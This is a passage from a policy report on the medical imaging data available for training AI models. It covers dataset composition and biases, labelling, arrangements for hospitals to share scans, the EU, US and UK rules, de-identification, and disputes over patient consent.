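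| Collection | Source | Images | Female | Average age | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One Boston hospital | 377,110 | 47.5% | 61.6 | 38.3% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 224,316 | 40.7% | 60.6 | 10.0% |
| PadChest | Spain | 160,845 | 49.6% | 58.6 | 31.4% |
| NIH | NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 44.0% | 46.6 | 58.4% |
| VinDr | Two hospitals in Hanoi | 18,000 | – | – | 70.7% |

Together the datasets hold about 892,000 images, 80% of them from three American institutions. The sexes are fairly balanced, and the average ages are plausible for hospital patients. But the share of healthy images ranges from 10% to 71%, a difference that can let a model trained on the pooled images use the hospital as a shortcut for diagnosis. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also notes that, of the five public datasets it used, only MIMIC and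 CheXpert record race. Researchers cannot use the other three to check whether a model works equally well for different racial groups.

Information about scanners is scarcer still. The NIH and CheXpert X-rays were released as ordinary picture files, without the DICOM headers that normally name the machine. Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets*, warn more generally that public images may have been processed in ways that make them differ from those in clinical practice.

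### Four larger collections, and how each is narrow

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a US government-funded collection of scans from many hospitals. It began as a resource for building COVID-19 software, so it consists largely of chest X-rays and CTs. Researchers can download most of the data once they accept its terms, but MIDRC keeps some cases back for independent testing. This is unusual and useful, because developers cannot tune a model to scans they have not seen. MIDRC staff also compare its patients with the US census to see which groups are missing. Children make up only 1% to 2% of patients in collections like this one.

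The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), funded by the US National Cancer Institute, publishes many separate datasets, each from its own trial or research project, and most are free to download. The files usually keep their DICOM headers, so developers can often find out which scanner took an image. Labels range from detailed tumour outlines to none. The European Society of Radiology's AI blog describes a study of breast cancer data that found TCIA's datasets often too heterogeneous to use directly for building models. This complicates the claim that diverse data helps models, because a collection can vary in ways that should help a model and also in ways that only add work, such as different file layouts and different names for the same thing.

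EUCAIM, the European Union's cancer imaging project, started in 2023 with 21 clinical sites in 12 countries and planned to reach at least 30 data providers in 15 countries. Hospitals can upload scans to a central store or keep them on their own servers, connected to the network. Researchers can see what exists in a public catalogue and then apply for access. Of the four collections, EUCAIM comes closest to the kind of data needed, judging by the pooling experiments, because it aims for many sites, several countries and a common description of the data. But it covers only cancer, so developers may have to get scans of healthy people at the same hospitals from another source.

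UK Biobank's imaging collection is large but has little variety. UK Biobank finished scanning 100,000 volunteers in 2025, and the images include MRI scans of the brain, heart and abdomen. All four of its dedicated centres used the same scanner models and protocols. This is sensible for medical research, where a difference between two brains should not come from the machine, but it makes the collection very poorly suited to training a model to handle scans from unfamiliar machines.

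UK Biobank's participants are also a narrow group. It recruited people aged 40 to 69, so there are no children, and only about one in 18 of those invited took part. Those who did were healthier than the general population and about 95% white. The scans come with software measurements and links to health records, but not with a radiologist's reading of each one. A developer could use them to pretrain a foundation model or to learn what normal ageing looks like, but would find few examples of the acute illness common in hospitals.

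Research trials narrow the data in a similar way. The National Lung Screening Trial, for example, scanned only current and former smokers and followed a set protocol.

### Copies of copies

Counting datasets overstates the amount of public data, because some datasets repackage images that others had already released. In the survey of children's data, 16 of the 180 datasets did this, and eight of those 16 left out patients' ages that their sources had given. The training set for MedSAM, the general outlining tool, combined 26 public datasets into nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines, with no information on the distribution of ages. By the survey's estimate, the training set included about 14 children among 8,508 patients.

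*Copycats* (2024) examined medical images on Kaggle and Hugging Face, two websites where anyone can upload a dataset. It found duplicates, vague licences, missing metadata and no permanent identifiers. Because of duplicates, a test set that a developer believes is external can contain images from the training set.

*New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that tried to define what a usable dataset needs. A panel of 33 experts started with 16 possible requirements. After two rounds of rating, they dropped one as impractical and merged another, which left the 14 items of the TRAM-AI checklist. Each item needed at least 75% agreement that it was both critical and feasible.

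The researchers then tried the checklist on ten public datasets. Compliance was 90% for storing the data in a trusted repository, removing patients' identities and recording which images belong to which patient. It was 30% for a standard key that assigns cases to training and test sets, and 10% for an automatic check that the downloaded files are intact.

"Unusable" is too strong a word for a dataset that lacks a key or a file check. If the dataset records which images belong to which patient, a developer can divide the patients into training and test sets in an afternoon. Without a key, though, two teams will divide them differently, so nobody can compare their scores properly. A missing file check is about as minor a problem. Ten datasets are also a small sample. If three of them have a key, the true share among public datasets could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. None of the five items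 for which Yesil gives results concerns the scanner, the hospital or how the hospital chose its cases, which matter more for whether a model will work elsewhere.

### Why labels are scarcer than scans

Radiologists directly labeled only 0.4% of the images in CheXpert: the 234 in its validation set and the 668 in its test set. Software produced the labels for the 223,414 training images from radiologists' written reports. Radiologists labeled all 18,000 images in VinDr by hand, which is one reason it is much smaller than CheXpert.

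Experts who can label scans are expensive, and hospitals need them to read new scans. Contests get around this by recruiting volunteers. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) offers datasets from its annual AI challenges, with labels from radiologists who specialise in the relevant part of the body. Another option is to have software draw the labels and experts check them. For *AortaSeg-60*, a set of CT scans of the body's main artery, two radiologists looked at every case and confirmed that the automatic outline was present and covered the right region. This check is far quicker than drawing the outlines by hand, but it would not catch an outline that was consistently a few millimetres too wide.

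Large language models have made labels that can be extracted from reports cheaper to produce, because they do not need the custom training that Flanders and colleagues describe. A hospital with a million old X-rays and their reports can label them all for any findings it chooses, and relabel them later for different ones. Applying one set of rules to reports from several hospitals could also remove some of the false differences in prevalence caused by inconsistent labelling software.

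The labels still describe the report rather than the image. A radiologist who checks the position of a breathing tube may not mention an old rib fracture, and a program that treats unmentioned findings as absent will label the scan as having no fracture. A report may also mention pneumonia because of a fever or an earlier scan, when the image alone would not show it. If the radiologist missed a tumour, the label will omit it too, and a model trained on many such labels may learn to miss similar tumours. Reports usually don't contain outlines, so language models do little for tasks in which experts spend half an hour outlining a single scan.

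Small error rates matter most for rare findings. Suppose a language model labels 100,000 reports, correctly flagging 95% of those that describe a finding and wrongly flagging 2% of the others. If 20,000 reports describe the finding, the model produces 19,000 correct positive labels and 1,600 wrong ones, so 8% of the positives are wrong. If only 2,000 describe it, the model produces 1,900 correct positive labels and 1,960 wrong ones, so more than half of the positives are wrong. Automatic labels therefore need the most checking for rare diseases, for which developers also most need extra cases.

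The same arithmetic applies between hospitals. A language model with identical error rates everywhere will still give less reliable positive labels at a hospital where the disease is uncommon. Its error rates may also differ, because radiologists in different hospitals write in different styles and languages. A shared collection would therefore need a human check at each site. The work is manageable, since a radiologist at each hospital could estimate the share of positive labels that are wrong to within about six percentage points by comparing 300 randomly chosen ones with the images.

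## Arrangements for sharing scans

Most of the scans that public collections lack already exist in hospital archives. Hospitals can share them in five main ways, and the table gives an example of each: the NIH chest X-ray collection, the MIMIC-CXR chest X-ray collection, the German university hospital network RACOON, Britain's new Health Data Research Service (HDRS), and the agreement behind the retinal system at Moorfields Eye Hospital.

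| Arrangement and example | Who holds the scans | Who may train on them | Patients' choice | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release: NIH chest X-rays | Anyone who downloads a copy | Anyone, including companies | US rules require no consent for de-identified scans | US government | All users equally |
| Controlled archive: MIMIC-CXR | The archive and every approved user | Researchers who take a course and sign an agreement | None; an ethics board waived consent | US research grants | Approved researchers |
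| Secure data environment: HDRS | Existing NHS custodians | Approved academic, NHS and commercial users | Patients in England can opt out | UK government and the Wellcome Trust | Approved users, and the NHS if care improves |
| Consortium: RACOON | Each hospital | Members' projects | Depends on local law and ethics boards | German government | Member hospitals |
| Commercial licence: Moorfields and DeepMind | The hospital and the company | The company | No individual consent; the hospital left out patients who had objected | The company | The company owns the model; the hospital may use it free for a time |

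Open release is the easiest arrangement for developers. The NIH put its chest X-rays online in 2017, and anyone can download them without applying. But a hospital cannot recall a scan once people have downloaded it, so copies stay in use even if a patient later objects or a radiologist finds a wrong label. Developers can also tune their models to any test set they can download.

Archives that require users to apply for access give hospitals some legal protection. Users of MIMIC-CXR take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass the scans on. They still receive a copy of the scans, so the agreement can deter misuse but can't prevent it. *HDRS could be good* (2026), by the British patient-privacy group medConfidential, cites a March 2026 report that records from UK Biobank, which also vets its users, had appeared online.

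In a secure data environment, users analyse the scans inside the custodian's computing system and take away only results that staff have checked. This makes copying the scans much harder, but the developer depends on the custodian's computers. An environment built for statistics on patient records may have no computers suitable for training a large network on images. If ten hospitals keep their scans in ten environments, a developer who needs all ten sets must still get permission to combine them, or use federated learning.

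Hospitals can form a consortium without sharing scans. In August 2026, twelve American health systems that care for nearly 20 million patients a year formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc, a company that sells imaging software. Aidoc (2026) lists three aims: to design AI-supported workflows, to measure their effect on the safety, quality and speed of diagnosis, and to turn what works into practices that any hospital can adopt. None of these involves pooling scans or training a common model. ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* points out that the project is not a neutral comparison of products, because Aidoc also supplies the software. The project could still be useful if the members publish separate results for each site and scanner, which manufacturers rarely do. Aidoc expects the first results in 2027.

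RACOON comes closer to what a developer needs because its hospitals label scans to a common specification and keep them on servers that members' projects can access.

Under a commercial licence, a hospital and a company negotiate their own terms. Moorfields, for example, gave DeepMind about a million de-identified eye scans. In return, Moorfields, but no other hospital, received a cleaned and labelled database for non-commercial research and the right to use any approved product free of charge at its 30 sites for five years.

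### The European Health Data Space

From 2029, European hospitals will have to provide access to health data through secure environments for "secondary use", meaning uses other than the patient's own care. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which set up the European Health Data Space, applies this requirement to almost all holders of health data, with exemptions for individuals and very small companies. The list of data covered includes electronic health records but does not name scans, although the preamble includes radiology images among the typical contents of those records.

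The European Union permits secondary use for training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems and software in medical devices. Companies can apply as well as universities. Nobody may use the data for advertising, or to decide who gets a job, insurance or credit. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each country must set up. The application describes the data, the purpose, the safeguards and the computing power needed. One application can cover several countries.
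2. The body decides within three months of receiving a complete application, and can take three more.
3. It requests the scans from the hospitals, which have three months to deliver them. The body can extend this by another three.
4. It makes the scans available in a secure environment within two months, unless it specifies a longer period.

The steps add up to eight months, or 14 with both extensions. The hospitals' deadline may be the hardest to meet, since Magudia and colleagues needed the full time it allows just to retrieve scans from their own hospitals. A hospital that misses the deadline risks a penalty for each day of delay, though each country decides whether to fine public bodies.

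The rules on secondary use apply to most data from 26 March 2029, and to clinical trials, research cohorts and genetic data from March 2031. The European Union will not require record systems to handle scans in its common exchange format until March 2031, so for the first two years developers may have to reconcile scans and reports that hospitals have organised differently.

The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to settle the application forms, the technical requirements for secure environments and the minimum contents of dataset descriptions. It has asked for comments on draft technical rules for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national bodies, according to forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission*. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the EU's general data protection law so that coded records would not count as personal data when held by an organisation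 with no realistic means of identifying the patients.

The European Union lets users download only non-personal data from a secure environment, and the article on downloads does not mention trained models. RACOON's organisers decided that a model is not patient data, but a European access body might decide otherwise because models can leak details of their training scans. A developer could then spend a year obtaining scans and be unable to download the model trained on them.

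Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. A permit can last ten years, so a developer could keep using a patient's scans for that long after the patient objects, and perhaps longer if the body extends the permit. Countries may also let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out, for public health tasks or important research, if there is no other timely way to get the information.

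### American and British rules

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital release de-identified scans without asking patients. The hospital can de-identify the scans by removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. These identifiers include names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and all dates except the year. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, in which case some of these details can stay.

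Removing exact dates from shared scans makes patients harder to identify. Suppose a hospital scans 100 people a day, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 70 years, and someone knows that a 57-year-old neighbour had a scan there on 3 March. If the file includes the date, she is the only match about half the time, because on average fewer than one other woman of her age had a scan that day. If the file shows only the year, about 260 women match.

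For research, a hospital can also release a "limited data set", which keeps dates and towns but requires the recipient to sign an agreement. This suits imaging well, because researchers can use the dates to tell when a scanner or its software changed. None of these routes requires a hospital to remove the scanner's make and model. But the list of 18 identifiers includes device serial numbers, and a cautious hospital may delete everything about the machine.

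Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that changes to the HIPAA rule in November 2026 give hospitals 15 days to provide patients with their records and let patients transfer the records to an app free of charge. The changes might make it easier for patients to donate their own scans, but patients who volunteer are rarely typical.

Britain's plan centres on the Health Data Research Service (HDRS). The OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) describes a government-owned company that will handle requests to a national network of secure data environments, with diagnostic images among the data on offer. When the prime minister announced the service, Digital Health's *DHSC announces creation of £600m Health Data Research Service* (2025) reported that the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, were investing up to £600 million in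 it. The service launched in July 2026, according to BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026).

The Health Data Research Service will leave scans with their existing custodians and provide coordination and access, according to Becaris Publishing's *Health Data Research Service*. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, supports this design. Its *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026) cites an analysis prepared for Wellcome, which found that centralisation had "repeatedly failed" because of governance objections and public opposition. The ABPI adds that the service needs its own powers to process and link data, because some custodians lack the staff or legal authority to do so.

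Imaging is at an early stage in this plan. NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* promised the first services by the end of 2026. On 6 December, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million for eleven projects. One will link data from 750,000 NHS heart scans to patients' health records to find out who is most at risk of heart disease and what affects survival. Another will compare children's treatment at 14 hospitals and prepare for a national network of secure environments for children's data, which could eventually help with the shortage of children's scans. Neither project will create a collection for training imaging models. A regional project described in South West SDE's *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects* (2026) comes closer, with plans to link clinical images to patient records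 for research on automated image analysis in surgical planning.

### Removing identities from scans

A scan can identify a patient through the text fields in its file, through writing in the image, or through the anatomy itself.

The text fields are the simplest to clean. Software deletes each identifying field in the DICOM header, blanks it or replaces it with a code. The DICOM standard lists the fields to treat this way. The basic version of the list covers the hospital's name, the scanner's serial number, the name of the scanning protocol and the private fields in which manufacturers store some technical settings. Optional versions keep details of the device. A hospital that applies only the basic version protects its patients but discards some information developers need to find scanner effects.

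A common way to hide dates is to shift all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, so a scan taken 90 days after surgery still appears 90 days after it. But the shift differs between patients, so a developer can no longer tell from the dates which scans came before a software upgrade like the one in Scotland. Recording the software version with every scan solves this without revealing the date.

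Writing in the image itself is common in ultrasound, digitised film and screenshots saved to the archive. Cleaning programs black out the areas where a particular machine prints the patient's name, or use text recognition to find writing anywhere in the image. After the MIMIC-CXR images were cleaned using text recognition, people checked 6,900 of them and found no identifying information. By a standard rule, zero errors in 6,900 images means the true rate is probably below 3/6,900, or 0.04%. At that rate, up to about 160 of the collection's 377,110 images could still contain a name or number.

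Black boxes can also cause a problem, because if one hospital's software always blanks the top left corner, a model can recognise the hospital from the box. Zech and colleagues showed that networks can already identify a hospital from most parts of an X-ray, so the boxes may make little difference. They could matter more in a collection with few other differences between hospitals.

Head scans are harder to anonymise because they include the skin. A program can separate skin from air by brightness and reconstruct the face in three dimensions. Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested this in 2019 with 84 volunteers who had had a brain MRI. Face-recognition software compared the reconstructed faces with photographs of the volunteers, and its first choice was correct for 70 of the 84. Random guessing would have matched about one. The test was easier than a real attack because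 the right photograph was always among the 84, but anyone with a large collection of labelled photographs could attempt the same kind of matching.

The usual defence is to remove, blur or replace the face before releasing the scan. The same group later found that software could still match some of the altered scans. Removing the face also makes the scan useless for some purposes, such as planning radiotherapy for cancers of the mouth or jaw. A model trained only on heads without faces will be used in the clinic on scans with faces intact, so de-identification itself causes an acquisition shift. Secure environments can avoid some of these problems by leaving the face in place and restricting who sees the scan.

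### Objections and replies

One dispute has shaped how people think about hospitals sharing data with technology companies, although it did not involve scans. In 2015 the Royal Free London, an NHS hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors about sudden kidney damage. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not adequately told patients about a use they would not have expected. The regulator required changes but did not fine the trust. A later claim for damages on behalf of the patients failed, most recently in the Court of Appeal in 2024.

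A second dispute arose after the University of Chicago gave Google patient records that had no names but included visit dates and doctors' free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both in 2019, arguing that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with the location data it collects from phones. A federal court dismissed the case in 2020. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because Dinerstein had not shown any actual harm, but it did not decide whether the transfer itself was lawful.

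The Chicago case shows that the risk of re-identification depends on what else the recipient knows as well as on the file, and a company with location data or photographs knows a great deal. Contracts can forbid re-identification, and the European Union backs its ban with fines of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. A secure environment offers better protection because it keeps the scans away from the recipient's other data. Unusual patients still face some risk. The only child in a region with a particular tumour can be identified from very little information, and such children are among the patients whose scans developers most need.

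Critics also object that hospitals share data without patients' agreement. The NHS lets patients in England opt out of having their data used for research and planning (*Choose if data from your health records is shared for research*, 2023). The opt-out does not generally cover data that the NHS has anonymised, but medConfidential argues that nobody should process the data of people who have opted out. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it complains that institutions work around patients' choices.

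Supporters of sharing scans without each patient's consent argue that most people do not object. Understanding Patient Data, a British group that studies public attitudes, finds that people support uses that benefit the public when safeguards are clear, decisions are made openly and patients are visibly involved. Supporters also argue that asking every patient for consent would make the data less representative. UK Biobank's volunteers, for example, are healthier and whiter than the UK population.

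That second argument supports opt-outs over individual consent, but it does not justify ignoring opt-outs. Losing 5% of patients at random would hardly affect a training set, but if a large share of one ethnic group opted out because they distrust the service, that would recreate the gap that sharing is supposed to close. Distrust can also spread quickly. When the NHS planned to collect family doctors' records in 2021, more than a million people opted out in about a month. ABPI describes the collapse of that plan, and of an earlier one called care.data, as the starkest examples of lost public trust. *UK’s £600 Million Health Data Research Service could unlock great benefits* (University of Liverpool, 2026) also describes trust as vital to the new service.

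The dispute over profit is about what the public gets back. Taxpayers and patients supply the scans, and a company sells the resulting product, sometimes to the hospitals that provided them. Defenders of such deals answer that archived scans earn nothing and that turning a model into an approved product is expensive. Moorfields negotiated a return in kind. Hospitals will have less room to bargain under the European regulation, which lets them recover the cost of making scans available but not charge for their commercial value. The public instead benefits from a requirement that users publish their results within 18 months of finishing.

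Hospitals have their own reasons to keep scans exclusive, since their researchers want to publish first, preparing data costs money, and buyers will pay more for an archive nobody else can use. In 2018 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, gave the start-up Paige exclusive rights to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides. Some of the hospital's leaders had a financial stake in Paige, and the hospital's pathologists protested. Paige later developed Virchow2, one of the most robust pathology models compared above. Exclusive deals can therefore produce good models, but nobody else can train on the same slides to test how much of the success came from the data.

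European Union law will limit this kind of exclusivity without ending it. Hospitals have to share even data protected by intellectual property rights or trade secrets. However, the national body that handles applications for data must refuse an application if sharing creates a serious risk to those rights that contracts or technical measures cannot resolve. How much exclusivity remains will depend largely on how readily these bodies accept claims of such a risk.

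Technical difficulty is becoming a weaker excuse for not sharing scans. Imaging Technology News' *Epic Introduces Diagnostic Image Exchange System* (2026) reports that American health systems using Epic's patient record software can now retrieve one another's full-quality scans with one click. This shows that hospitals can move scans between their archives when they want to. However, the system serves doctors treating a particular patient, so it provides neither permission for research nor labels.

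### What an arrangement must supply

The experiments and clinical studies suggest six requirements for an arrangement that is meant to make models work at more hospitals:

1. It should take some scans from many sites in preference to many scans from a few, and choose sites whose scanners and patients differ.
2. Every scan needs a site code and a record of how it was made, including the protocol and the scanner's software version.
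3. Each site should document its prevalence, case selection and labelling rules, and send healthy scans as well as diseased ones.
4. The organisers should recruit sites for the patients who are missing, above all children and people in low- and middle-income countries. Taking whatever the largest hospitals offer will not reach them.
5. Sites should add new scans whenever they replace a scanner or upgrade its software. A few hundred may be enough, judging by the Moorfields system.
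6. Some sites should supply no training data at all, and developers should be able to test on their scans without downloading them.

The table rates the five arrangements against this list. "Strong" means the arrangement suits the requirement well, "possible" means organisers could meet it with extra effort, and "weak" means the design makes it harder to meet. The ratings are judgements based on the examples and rules above, not measurements.

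| Requirement | Open release | Controlled archive | Secure data environment | Consortium | Commercial licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many different sites | Possible | Possible | Strong | Possible | Strong, for the buyer |
| Scanner and protocol records | Possible | Possible | Possible | Strong | Possible |
| Prevalence and label definitions | Possible | Possible | Possible | Strong | Possible |
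| Under-represented patients | Weak | Possible | Strong | Possible | Weak |
| New scans as equipment changes | Weak | Possible | Strong | Strong | Possible |
| Sites held back for testing | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |

Secure data environments rate well on coverage because a law or a national health service can bring in small and ordinary hospitals, while a consortium mostly attracts hospitals with spare staff and servers. But these ratings are based more on plans than results. The European system opens to applicants in 2029, and the HDRS has just started and, according to medConfidential, has funding for only five years. A service with an uncertain budget may struggle to keep adding scans as equipment changes.

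A commercial licence can cover many sites, but only one company benefits. Outsiders also cannot check the training data for gaps, such as the shortage of Philips images that may have caused the St. Gallen results.

Consortia can document their data more easily than national systems, because somebody at the hospital can explain a scan's label or a scanner setting that looks odd, and members can agree on definitions before they start. National systems have to get the same information through rules. The European Union will require a quality label for datasets that receive public funding. It covers the source of the data, its completeness and accuracy, checks for bias, and how well it represents the population, but does not specifically require the scanner model, the protocol or the rules for labelling disease. The Commission could add these for imaging when it sets the minimum contents of dataset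 descriptions, which it must do by March 2027. This would take little work, as most of the scanner details are already in the file headers.

Testing a model on scans from held-back sites requires less access to data than training does. A developer could submit a finished model to a secure environment, where staff could run it on scans the developer never sees and return only the scores. Scores for each scanner and patient group would carry far less risk of identifying anyone than copies of the scans. The European regulation already lists testing and evaluation among its permitted purposes.

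The national systems will do little for the regions with the fewest scans. Countries outside the EU can join the European network only from March 2035, and only if they open their own data on equivalent terms. A consortium that lets each member keep its scans, or a national programme like India's MIDAS, could start much sooner for hospitals in much of Africa or Latin America.
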